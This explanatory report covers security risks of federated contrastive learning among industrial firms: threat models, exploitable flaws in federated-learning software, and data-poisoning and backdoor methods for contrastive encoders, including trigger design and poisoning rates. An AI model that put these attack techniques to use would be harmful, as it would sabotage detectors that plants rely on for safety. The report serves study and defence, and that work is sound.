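# Security and privacy risks of federated contrastive learning in industrial and cross-company use

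## What is federated contrastive learning, and why do industrial firms use it?

In federated contrastive learning, several machines, sites or companies train one shared neural network on unlabelled data that stays with its owners. The method combines two older techniques. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by comparing examples with each other. Federated learning lets the owners of separate datasets build a joint model by exchanging changes to the model instead of the data.

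Four chemical plants owned by different companies might run similar pumps, each fitted with vibration sensors that take thousands of readings a second. All four operators would like software that recognises a worn bearing before the pump fails, and each could expect a better detector from four plants' readings than from its own. But the readings show how hard and how long a plant runs, so no operator wants to send them to a competitor. Very few of the recordings are labelled with the pump's condition, either. Sites that want to share an intrusion detector, which flags attacks in network traffic, have the same problems. Under federated contrastive learning, each plant trains a model on its own recordings and sends the trained model to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the four models and sends the average back for another round of training.

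### Why the plants cannot simply pool their readings

Labels are scarce because they are expensive. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling* that labelling fault data takes expert knowledge and costly downtime, while sensors produce unlabelled readings in bulk. Labels are also scarce in network security. Zeng (2025) assumes in *A Contrastive Federated Semi-Supervised Learning Intrusion Detection Framework* that networked robots hold no labelled traffic and that only a central server, whose owner can pay experts, has any.

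The data is also uneven. Plants differ in equipment, operating conditions, sensor set-up and failure rates, so one site may have hundreds of recordings of a fault that has never occurred at another. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". Participants usually also hold different amounts of data.

Firms also use it to keep their data confidential. In their review of industrial uses, *Contrastive Learning for Privacy Enhancements in Industrial Internet of Things*, Liu, Machacy and Kuniyilh (2026) note that a factory's energy meter data can reveal its schedules, machine cycles and production volume, and that detailed process measurements can reveal plant layout and control logic. Contracts and rules on cross-border data transfer also limit what firms can share. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues,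 2019) includes the case of a single company that cannot combine its data from different regions.

### How an encoder learns without labels

The plants together train an encoder, a network that turns an input, such as a short stretch of vibration, into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the pump recordings that Dai and colleagues collected at a partner factory, each input is 2,048 readings, or 0.4 seconds. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to inputs that are alike in ways that matter later, such as two recordings of the same kind of bearing damage.

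Contrastive learning has no labels showing which inputs are alike, so it makes its own pairs. The training program produces two altered copies of each recording. Dai and colleagues make a mildly altered copy by adding slight random noise and rescaling the signal, and a more strongly altered one by cutting the signal into segments, shuffling them and adding noise. Two copies of the same recording form a positive pair, and copies of different recordings form negative pairs. Training adjusts the encoder so that embeddings become more similar in positive pairs and less similar in negative pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

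The InfoNCE loss, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), expresses this aim as a number for training to reduce. Write $s^+$ for the similarity of the positive pair, $s^-_j$ for the similarities of the negative pairs, and $\tau$ for a setting known as the temperature. In the form now common, the loss for one input is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

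The fraction is the true partner's share of the total weight across all the candidates, so it works like the probability of picking the partner from among them. If the partner has all the weight, the loss is zero.

Suppose the positive similarity is 0.8, two negatives have similarities of 0.2 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0, whose exponentials are about 4.95, 1.49 and 1. The positive's share of the total is 4.95 / 7.44, or 0.665, and the loss is about 0.41. If the two copies of the recording had a similarity of only 0.2, the loss would be 0.98. Temperature controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. At a temperature of 0.1, the original similarities give a loss of only 0.003, because the negatives are much less similar than the positive and add almost nothing to the total.

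Contrastive training uses no knowledge of faults, so it treats two recordings from different healthy pumps as a negative pair, even though an engineer would call them the same. Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by treating two recordings as a positive pair when the model currently predicts the same fault class for both. The number of negatives also affects accuracy. Zeng's intrusion detector reached 77.09% accuracy when each training step compared 128 traffic records, 80.82% with 1,024 and 76.02% with 4,096. A small site may struggle to supply enough varied negatives, which is one reason to collaborate with other sites.

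### One round of training

Each plant is a participant, or "client" in most papers, and the coordinator is the "server". Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

1. The coordinator selects participants. With four plants it would normally take all of them.
2. It sends them the current encoder and the training program.
3. Each participant trains the encoder on its own data, often for several passes.
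4. The coordinator collects the updates.
5. It combines them into the next shared encoder, and the cycle starts again.

An update is either the retrained encoder or the difference between that encoder and the one the participant received. Combining updates goes by the name of aggregation, and the standard rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*:

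$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the encoder's weights (its adjustable numbers) after participant $k$ has trained, $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant holds, and $n$ is the total. If the four plants hold 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 recordings, their shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a particular weight is 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30 after training at the four plants, it becomes 0.24 in the next encoder. Some systems ignore the number of examples. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for example, counts every selected participant equally.

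Averaging the weights of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, so it sends every participant the same starting weights each round. Averaging works less well when participants' data differ, because each participant's training pulls the weights towards its own data distribution.

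### From shared encoder to fault detector

The finished encoder only produces embeddings, so a plant that wants to identify faults also needs a downstream model, which uses those embeddings for a particular task. The simplest method is to freeze the encoder (keep its weights fixed), run the plant's few labelled recordings through it, and train a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. Another plant can train a different classifier on the same encoder. A plant with more computing power can instead fine-tune the encoder, which means updating its weights along with the classifier's.

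*Federated Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) tests how much a federated contrastive encoder helps when few images are labeled. The experiment divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among five simulated participants and kept labels for 1% of the images. Ordinary federated training on those labels reached 26.68% accuracy, while fine-tuning a federated contrastive encoder on the same labels reached 50.00%. When each participant held only two of the ten classes, the figures fell to 17.72% and 26.03%, so the encoder still helped, but much less than before.

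### What leaves the participant

Federated contrastive learning systems differ in what participants send to the coordinator, and security depends heavily on this. In the simplest design, each participant runs contrastive learning locally and sends only its encoder weights, which the coordinator combines using FedAvg. Zeng's robots work this way, though the server also trains the averaged encoder on its own labelled traffic.

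Zhang and colleagues found two weaknesses in the plain design. An encoder trained only on cats and dogs can't embed cars sensibly. Even when the data is evenly divided, the participants' encoders become misaligned, and the same test image got embeddings more than 20 degrees apart. To address these problems, their system, FedCA, has each participant upload its weights along with vectors that a small extra network computes from the embeddings of its own examples. The coordinator gathers these vectors into a shared dictionary, which every participant uses as a source of additional negatives. FedCA also trains all the encoders to match a reference model trained on a small public dataset, which brought the angles below 10 degrees after ten rounds.

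When CIFAR-10 was split so that each participant held two classes, a simple classifier on the frozen FedCA encoder scored 68.01%, against 64.06% for the plain design. However, FedCA's dictionary entries come from individual private examples, so they may leak what those examples contain. *Federated SimCLR*, the design in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Federated Contrastive Learning* (2024), also aligns participants' embeddings but needs only some additional model parameters to do it. In Dai and colleagues' design, participants upload one average embedding per fault class instead of model weights.

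Model-contrastive training uses a contrastive loss mainly to handle uneven data across participants rather than to learn from unlabelled data, so results for one should not be read as results for the other. *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Li, He and Song, 2021) presents MOON, which passes each input through three models: the one being trained, the shared model the participant has just received, and the participant's own model from the previous round. The loss has the InfoNCE form, with the shared model's embedding as the positive and the old local model's as the only negative, so it keeps local training close to the shared model. MOON adds this term to an ordinary classification loss, which needs labels. Participants share only their model weights. With ten participants and uneven CIFAR-10 data, MOON reached 69.1% accuracy, against 66.3% for FedAvg and 46.3% for participants training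 alone.

### Many devices or a few organisations

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings that share the same mathematics but differ in most other ways. In cross-device federated learning, the participants are phones or sensors, potentially up to ten billion of them. Each will probably take part in a task only once, the coordinator does not address them individually, and 5% or more of those in a round may drop out. Google's mobile keyboard is a working example. Cross-silo federated learning typically has 2 to 100 participants, each an organisation or a data centre. The coordinator can identify each participant, and all of them can join every round.

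The four chemical plants are a cross-silo case. A manufacturer that trains across thousands of machines at its customers' sites is closer to cross-device. Each participant has more influence in a cross-silo system. Each of ten plants of equal size supplies a tenth of every average, while a single phone among thousands hardly changes it. The coordinator can also build up a history of a named company that takes part every month, but not of an anonymous sensor.

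### A worked application: FeCo

*FeCo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an intrusion detector for the Internet of Things, the cameras, sensors and controllers connected to ordinary networks. The participants are local gateways, which monitor the traffic of the devices behind them. For each type of device, the gateways use FedAvg to train one shared encoder, a small network with two hidden layers that turns 112 features of a connection into an embedding of 128 numbers.

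Unlike the method above, FeCo treats two benign connections as a positive pair, and a benign connection and an attack as a negative pair. Training therefore groups benign traffic into a tight cluster and pushes attacks away from it. A gateway then averages the embeddings of its benign traffic into a template and raises an alarm when a new connection is less similar to the template than 95% of the benign training traffic was. Although FeCo is federated and contrastive, it does not learn from unlabelled data, because someone must first label the training records as benign or attack.

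Wang and colleagues tested it on NSL-KDD, a standard benchmark of labelled network connections, which they divided among 50 gateways simulated on one server. They ran 15 rounds and compared the shared model with gateways that trained alone.

| Attack types in each gateway's data | Accuracy, federated | Accuracy, each gateway alone |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of every category | 85.65% | 81.91% |
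| One to four of the four categories | 86.23% | 82.62% |
| One category only | 85.53% | 67.66% |

The bottom row shows the strongest case for joining. A gateway that has seen only one category of attack does badly alone but loses almost no performance in the federation. Pooling all the data still did better, at 89.55%. The 8% improvement over earlier detectors that Wang and colleagues report comes from that pooled test, not from the federated one. In the first row's setting, the federated detector caught 81.15% of attacks but only 35% of attempts at unauthorised remote access. It also raised a false alarm on 8.41% of benign connections, which is a heavy load for whoever answers the alarms.

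### Industrial studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work includes real factory data but still simulates the federation. Dai and colleagues used three public sets of bearing recordings and 1,250 samples from pumps at their partner chemical factory. They simulated five participants with uneven shares of the data, and no separate companies took part. With labels on 10% of the data, they report accuracy gains of 1.15 to 7.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

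Zeng's robots are also simulated, and their traffic again comes from NSL-KDD, with 69,070 unlabelled records for the robots and 50,000 labelled ones for the server. The system reached 80.82% accuracy, compared with 76.67% without the contrastive step. These figures are not comparable with FeCo's, because Zeng's detector classified attacks by category, while FeCo's only detected whether there was an attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight model-contrastive federated learning with multi-center clustering for IoT intrusion detection*, extend the MOON idea by using earlier shared models as negatives. They also tested on benchmarks rather than in a deployment, and report 97.29% on ToN-IoT and 99.64% on Edge-IIoT, both newer than NSL-KDD.

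Liu and colleagues rate federated contrastive learning "very high" for industrial suitability, above every other approach they compare. The rating is a judgement based on a literature review, not an experiment. Firms have good reasons to want the method, but the published results come from simulations. We can infer little from them about how many firms already use it, because a company has few reasons to publish how its fault detector works.

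### Terms for attacks

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training, either by altering the training data (data poisoning) or by controlling a participant's local training or the update it submits (model poisoning). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In images, the trigger is often a small white square. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in a shared encoder through dishonest participants' updates, and the downstream models inherited the backdoors.

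Such experiments often report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that the downstream model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If the model labels 900 of 1,000 such recordings from damaged pumps as "healthy", the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, because routine testing would reveal a drop in clean accuracy.

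## Who can attack it, and through which points of entry?

An attacker can interfere at any of seven points between a vibration reading and the maintenance decision it influences. A sensor records the reading. A gateway, a small computer at the edge of the plant's network, stores it, and a training program uses it to adjust the encoder. The plant sends the resulting update across a network to the coordinator, which averages the updates and releases an encoder. Engineers then build fault detectors on that encoder.

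A company that trains on its own central dataset also has sensors and gateways, but its analysts can inspect a suspicious recording from any site. In a federation, only the plant that made the recording can inspect it.

| Point of entry | Who could reach it | What they could change or read | What a central data owner could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Site staff, contractors, intruders on the plant network | Falsify readings or add a trigger to them | Compare readings with those from similar machines at other sites |
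| Edge gateway | Intruders, vendors with remote access, plant staff | Read or alter all local recordings, copy the plant's login details | Run the same tests on every site's recordings |
| Local training code | The participant itself, software suppliers, a hijacker | Change how the program makes altered copies and pairs, or replace the trained encoder | Run the training on its own machines |
| Update channel | Eavesdroppers, network intruders, fake participants | Read, block or replace updates, or submit invented ones | Recompute a suspicious result from the recordings |
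| Coordinator | Its operator and administrators, anyone who exploits a flaw in its software | Read updates, drop or reweight them, alter the shared encoder | Retrain from the same data and compare the results |
| Released encoder | Whoever stores or distributes the file | Swap the encoder for another, or probe it for traces of training data | Trace odd behaviour to particular recordings, delete them and retrain |
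| Downstream user | Anyone who can feed inputs to the finished detector | Present the trigger, or learn about the training data from the responses | Search the training data for a suspected trigger |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. The 2025 edition separates control of the training data from control of the model, and counts malicious updates in federated learning as model control. A participant in federated learning has both capabilities, while someone who tampers with a pump sensor controls only data.

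### Attackers at a single plant

The weakest attacker stays outside the federation and tampers with a plant's data before training. A contractor with access to a pump could attach a device that adds a faint, regular vibration, or an intruder could alter readings on their way to the gateway. The plant then unknowingly trains on false recordings. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of poisoning in real-world federated systems, assumes that this kind of attacker cannot see the shared model. Under that assumption, the attacker has to prepare the false data in advance and cannot adapt it during training.

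An attacker who takes over the gateway can read every local recording, impersonate the plant and replace the training program. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), attackers can target how the program alters copies, forms pairs and chooses negatives. The coordinator receives only the resulting weights, so it cannot see which copies or pairs the program used.

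A dishonest partner company has the same powers without breaking in, because it owns the hardware and receives the current encoder every round. It might want to make a rival's detector miss a certain fault, or to learn how hard the rival runs its pumps. It could also send worthless updates and still collect the finished encoder.

Kuniyilh and Machacy describe attacks by one or a few participants as particularly dangerous in industrial and cross-company systems, because nobody can inspect the raw data centrally. They find no solid work on backdoors in sensor data, so this danger is inferred mainly from experiments on images.

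An attacker can hide more easily when participants' data differ. An honest plant with unusual pumps will send unusual updates, which the coordinator may not be able to tell from malicious ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and concluded that such differences make poisoning easier and weaken the usual defences, including robust aggregation.

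Some designs give participants a second way to influence each other, besides the averaged model. In FedCA, a dishonest participant could upload invented vectors to the shared dictionary of negatives and so affect the others' training directly.

### Fake participants and colluding partners

An attacker can also invent participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake participants with compromised ones, which are real devices under an attacker's control. Fake participants take little effort to create because free software that imitates Android phones lets one computer pose as many participants, and the attacker has no antivirus program to evade. The weakness of fake participants is that they have no real data.

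Mozaffari and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack. The attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and uses the synthetic images to craft updates for many fake devices. They suggest this could happen in networks of cameras and Wi-Fi routers, where an attacker can buy access to devices that criminals have already hijacked. They consider Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri well protected against large numbers of fake devices, but applications built on third-party code may not be.

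An attacker is unlikely to get many fake companies into a consortium whose members have all signed a contract, though one owner could join through two subsidiaries and be counted as two members. A manufacturer that enrols its customers' machines automatically is more exposed, since an attacker who learns how a machine registers could register machines that do not exist.

Two of five partner companies could collude, supplying 40% of an equally weighted average and agreeing on a trigger in advance. Attackers can also do damage without colluding, as in the model poisoning attack that *XFED* (2026) describes.

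Some attacks also require copies of the honest participants' updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers this impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant, compute a malicious update and still submit it before the deadline. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) points out that radio is a broadcast medium, so a participant may overhear its neighbours' updates. Encrypting the wireless links would prevent most of this eavesdropping, and even without encryption the attacker would still have to meet the deadline.

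### The coordinator and the finished encoder

The coordinator may be one of the companies, an equipment supplier or a cloud provider. Researchers call a coordinator curious if it follows the procedure but studies the updates for clues about the data, and malicious if it departs from the procedure. A malicious coordinator could ignore one plant's updates, give another's extra weight or send a tampered encoder to a single plant. The plants would struggle to notice this, because each sees only its own update and the encoder that comes back.

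Secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the coordinator but also makes them harder to check for poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, nine of them from industry. Five of the nine did not list secure aggregation. All 14 offered FedAvg, and 11 listed no protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offered Krum, a rule that filters out suspicious updates.

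After training, the encoder is stored as a file, and an attacker who can replace that file on a server does not need to poison the training. A company that obtains the encoder later may also not know who took part in training it.

A backdoor takes effect only when its trigger appears in an input while the detector is running. At a plant, inserting the trigger usually means reaching a sensor or its connection to the detector. A rival that can poison the encoder from its own site may have no such access at another company's plant, so it might choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the vibration of a particular pump model.

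### Flaws in federated learning software

An attacker may be able to get in through an ordinary security flaw in the federated learning software, without poisoning anything. On 28 April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in NVIDIA FLARE, a framework that organisations use to train models together. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists version 2.7.2 as the fix for all three.

The most serious flaw was in FLARE's web dashboard. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker who could reach the dashboard over a network could bypass its access controls without an account, and might then tamper with data or run code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on the following day, but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Because the flaw was in the user management system,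 an intruder might also have been able to enrol a fake participant.

The second flaw is more useful to a dishonest partner. FLARE packs the objects it sends, such as arrays of weights, into a format called FOBS, and the receiving program unpacks, or deserialises, them. If it does this without enough checks, a specially made message can make it run the sender's code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* describes a flaw of this type, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA FLARE SDK FOBS Deserialization CVE-2026-24186* (2026) adds that an attacker needs only network access and a low-privilege account, both of which a member of the federation would normally have. If the coordinator unpacks such a message, a company with a small share of the average could take over the computer that calculates it.

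The third flaw, with a severity of 6.5, also requires a low-privilege account. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026), it involves path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside its permitted folder, and could disclose information.

FLARE had a similar problem before version 2.1.4. It used pickle, a Python format that can carry executable instructions, and OSV's *PYSEC-2022-257* (2022) warns that an attacker on the network could run code without any privileges. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) reports that another framework, vantage6, used pickle by default until version 4.0.0, though an attacker there needed high privileges.

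Some suppliers do not fix reported flaws. *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a remotely exploitable deserialisation flaw in the server component of FedML, up to version 0.8.9. The vendor did not respond to the warning, and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026), published later that month, lists no fixed version. *CVE-2026-5535*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers a path traversal flaw in FedML's message handler for which an exploit is already public.

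Searches for flaws in Flower, another popular framework, can return results for an unrelated program with the same name. OSV's *GHSA-q4qm-xhf9-4p8f* (2022) describes a serious login bypass in that other Flower, a monitoring tool for the task-queue software Celery. A brief search finds no disclosed flaw in the federated Flower or in OpenFL, a similar framework. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because fewer people may have looked.

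Central training systems also have security flaws, but a company that trains on its own data can keep its training servers off the internet. A coordinator in federated learning has to accept large, complex files from other companies, often for months.

### What industrial sites add

An attacker can target whichever member is slowest to patch. Plants often keep control equipment for decades, and many install patches only during planned shutdowns. If five companies use FLARE, the coordinator can install version 2.7.2 in an afternoon, while a gateway at one plant may run the old version until the next shutdown.

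Equipment vendors often have remote access to maintain their machines. One pump manufacturer may serve several members of the same federation. An intruder who steals its credentials could reach all of them, so companies that depend on the same vendor's gateway are not independent participants. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical processes. It urges operators to demand that vendors be transparent about how their products use AI.

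The partners may also be competitors. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a firm could gain an advantage by lowering the accuracy of a rival's service by a few percentage points. The rival might never notice, because it would have no benchmark showing that its model could have reached 85% instead of 80%. Sabotage is less attractive inside a federation because the saboteur also receives the damaged encoder, although it could keep a better one for itself. A backdoor avoids this problem because only the attacker knows the trigger.

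### How large a share can an attacker control?

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker controls some percentage of participants, and the results depend heavily on that percentage. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers were setting the percentage far too high. Leading attack papers assumed up to 25%, and papers on defences up to 50%. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million phones.

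They also considered what such an attack would cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. A team with that much access could make money more directly by stealing login details or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of the phones, but could probably control the coordinator as well.

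One study concluded that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of participants when poisoning data, and at most 0.01% when manipulating updates, which requires breaking into the device. It then tested attacks at both limits against plain averaging in simulated systems with thousands of participants.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01% of participants |
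|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence. The label fits the data poisoning results, but a loss of ten percentage points in accuracy caused by one participant in ten thousand looks less reassuring. Their case is stronger for systems with a simple defence, such as a limit on the size of each update, where attacks by even 1% of participants usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. All these attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results do not show how well the same systems would resist a backdoor.

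Later researchers have only partly accepted these limits. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts them for its experiments. *HYDRA-FL* (2024) calls 20% "unreasonable in practical FL settings" but uses it anyway, to match earlier work on defences. Mozaffari and colleagues think the right figure depends on who can join. They put it below 1% where the attacker has to compromise real devices, but above 10% where fake ones can join.

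Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker controls 1% to 10% of participants, and emphasise that large systems pick participants at random. If a system picks ten of its 100 participants per round, an attacker must control 71 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four picked. A device with a one-in-ten chance of selection has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds. Many published attacks still assume that attackers can take part in any round they choose.

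Under these more realistic conditions, backdoors still worked but became less reliable. Several attacks remained strong on images and text. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective and three others did poorly. Adding more attackers did not always help. *XFED* shows a clearer relationship between the share of attackers and the damage for attacks on overall accuracy. In a simulation with 10,000 participants, 1% of whom trained in each round, the damage score rose from 22.47 with 5% attackers to 73.22 with 20%, despite a robust aggregation rule. At the higher score, the model was nearly unusable.

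All of this concerns systems with many participants. In a federation of $K$ companies with equal weights, one dishonest member has a share of $1/K$, which is 20% when there are five companies. With 100 companies, the share is still 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. A federation would need at least 10,000 companies for a single attacker to fall within that limit.

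One malicious partner in a federation of five companies makes up 20% of the participants, a share that *HYDRA-FL* calls unreasonable. This attacker doesn't need to hijack any phones. It also doesn't have to wait to be selected for a training round, because company federations normally include every member in every round.

A dishonest company's share of the average can be even larger under FedAvg, which weights each company by the number of examples it reports. Suppose five companies have 20,000 recordings each, but one reports 80,000. The reported total is 160,000, so the dishonest company contributes half of the average. The coordinator cannot check the count because it never sees the recordings. It can instead give every company equal weight or cap the number of recordings used for weighting. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each participant's dataset was an effective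 defence against data poisoning in large systems.

They think company federations are safe for a different reason. In their experiments, data poisoning was completely ineffective in these federations, even against plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there, but argue that it is unlikely to be a major risk because members, such as banks and hospitals, have contracts and professionals maintain their software.

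The argument has some force, because a consortium knows its members and can audit them, and a company that gets caught could face a lawsuit and lose its partners. But a contract deters cheating only if the other members can detect it and prove who did it. Both are hard when a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact and nobody else can examine the cheat's data. A contract also doesn't restrain a criminal who has taken over a member's gateway, and professional maintenance is harder to count on in a plant that patches once a year than in a bank. A hijacked member seems a more likely threat than a dishonest one, and it would have the same 20%.

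An attacker who can reach only a sensor can tamper with far less of the data. If each of the five companies monitors 200 similar pumps and someone falsifies the readings from one pump, the false recordings make up 0.1% of the total. That may still be enough to plant a backdoor, since Kuniyilh and Machacy report that Carlini and Terzis did so in centrally trained contrastive image models by poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data.

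## How can an encoder be poisoned when its training data has no labels?

An attacker can poison labelled training data by attaching false labels. Suppose one company holds all its pump recordings centrally, and an engineer has marked each one "healthy" or "damaged". If an attacker adds a faint hum to a few hundred recordings of damaged pumps and marks them "healthy", the model learns to associate the hum with healthy pumps. Contrastive learning has no labels to falsify, so the attacker instead tries to make the encoder give any recording with the hum an embedding close to those of healthy pumps. A classifier the company later trains on this encoder will then probably classify that recording as healthy.

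The attack also depends on the downstream classifier, which the attacker does not control. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) made encoders confuse particular images with a class the attacker chose. The attack succeeded every time for most of the ten classes tested, but only 11% of the time for "dog". The downstream classifier recognised only 49.5% of real dogs, so it often gave a different label to an embedding that resembled a dog's.

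An attacker can tamper with the training data or change the weights of an encoder that someone has already trained.

### Images with captions

Captions make poisoning easier because they work almost like labels. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes each image's embedding similar to its caption's. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small checkerboard pattern on assorted images and paired them with captions about a class they chose, such as basketball.

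Training can make such a pair similar by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions because changing how the encoder treats one pattern is easier than changing the embeddings of all those captions.

One study used three million captioned images for training. With 300 poisoned images (0.01%), the trigger worked 50% of the time. Changing the class of one particular image took only three poisoned examples, which succeeded 40% of the time. In a backdoored encoder, two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images.

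The number of poisoned images mattered more than their share of the data. The same 300 poisoned images worked about as well among 50,000 images as among three million, so collecting more data gives little protection. Larger encoders were easier to poison. An encoder with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million consistently acquired it.

The 50% figure applies when the model classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". A classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings was sometimes unaffected by the backdoor.

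*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tests a cheaper version of the attack on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could buy enough of the domains hosting these images to replace 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set. In a simulation on a local copy, replacing that many images changed the class assigned to a chosen image 60% of the time, even though the attacker could not edit any captions.

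Vibration recordings do not usually have captions. But a company that trained on recordings paired with maintenance notes would probably have the same weakness.

### Images without captions

Without captions, an attacker has to exploit the positive pairs that the training program makes from each image. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) added a coloured square only to images of the class they wanted to imitate, such as Rottweilers. An encoder can easily learn to detect the square because, unlike the dogs, it always looks the same. Since the square appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them. The equivalent at a plant would be to add the hum only to recordings of healthy pumps. An engineer who later labelled those recordings would correctly call them healthy.

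Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 images, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. They then counted how many test images with the trigger the downstream classifier wrongly assigned to the chosen class. The average count rose from 23 to 461 with MoCo v2, a popular contrastive method, and from 15 to 1,442 with BYOL, a related method that uses no negative pairs. The test set contained 5,000 images, so the attack success rates were about 9% and 29%.

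They also tried two older methods that learn without labels but do not compare altered copies. The attack barely affected them, but their accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 50% for MoCo v2 and 60% for BYOL. Matching altered copies seems to make an encoder more accurate but also easier to poison.

Later attacks used random cropping more deliberately. The training program cuts two random regions from an image, enlarges them to a standard size and treats them as a positive pair. Liu and colleagues join an image containing the trigger to an image of the chosen class, side by side or one above the other. When one crop falls on each half, training pulls the embeddings of the trigger and the class together.

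Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, refined this idea in an attack called CorruptEncoder. The attacker cuts out an object of the chosen class, such as a dog, and pastes it onto an unrelated background together with the trigger. Three pictures of the class are enough. The attack works best when one crop shows only the dog and the other shows the trigger without the dog. For crops of size $s$, write $p_1(s)$ for the probability that the first crop falls inside the dog and $p_2(s)$ for the probability that the second contains the whole trigger but no part of the dog. Crop sizes vary evenly up to the background's shorter side, $S$, so the overall probability is

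$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

In a side-by-side layout, this probability is highest when the background is as tall as the dog and about twice as wide, with the dog at one end and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. In the experiments, attack success also peaked at this width.

When Saha and colleagues forced the trigger to appear in only one of the two copies, the number of errors fell from 461 to 52. This result does not necessarily contradict the explanation above, because both copies still came from a picture of a dog, and the encoder could match them by ignoring the trigger. In a CorruptEncoder pair, one crop may contain the trigger and the other the dog, so the encoder can match them only by linking the two. Both explanations could be right, each for its own attack.

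### How cropping and recolouring weaken a trigger

Random cropping can also remove or distort the trigger. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) placed a small square in the lower-right corner of each poisoned image, and the attack did no better than chance. Their own attack, CTRL, spreads the trigger over the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. CTRL strengthens certain frequencies in the image's colours, which produces a repeating pattern too faint to see.

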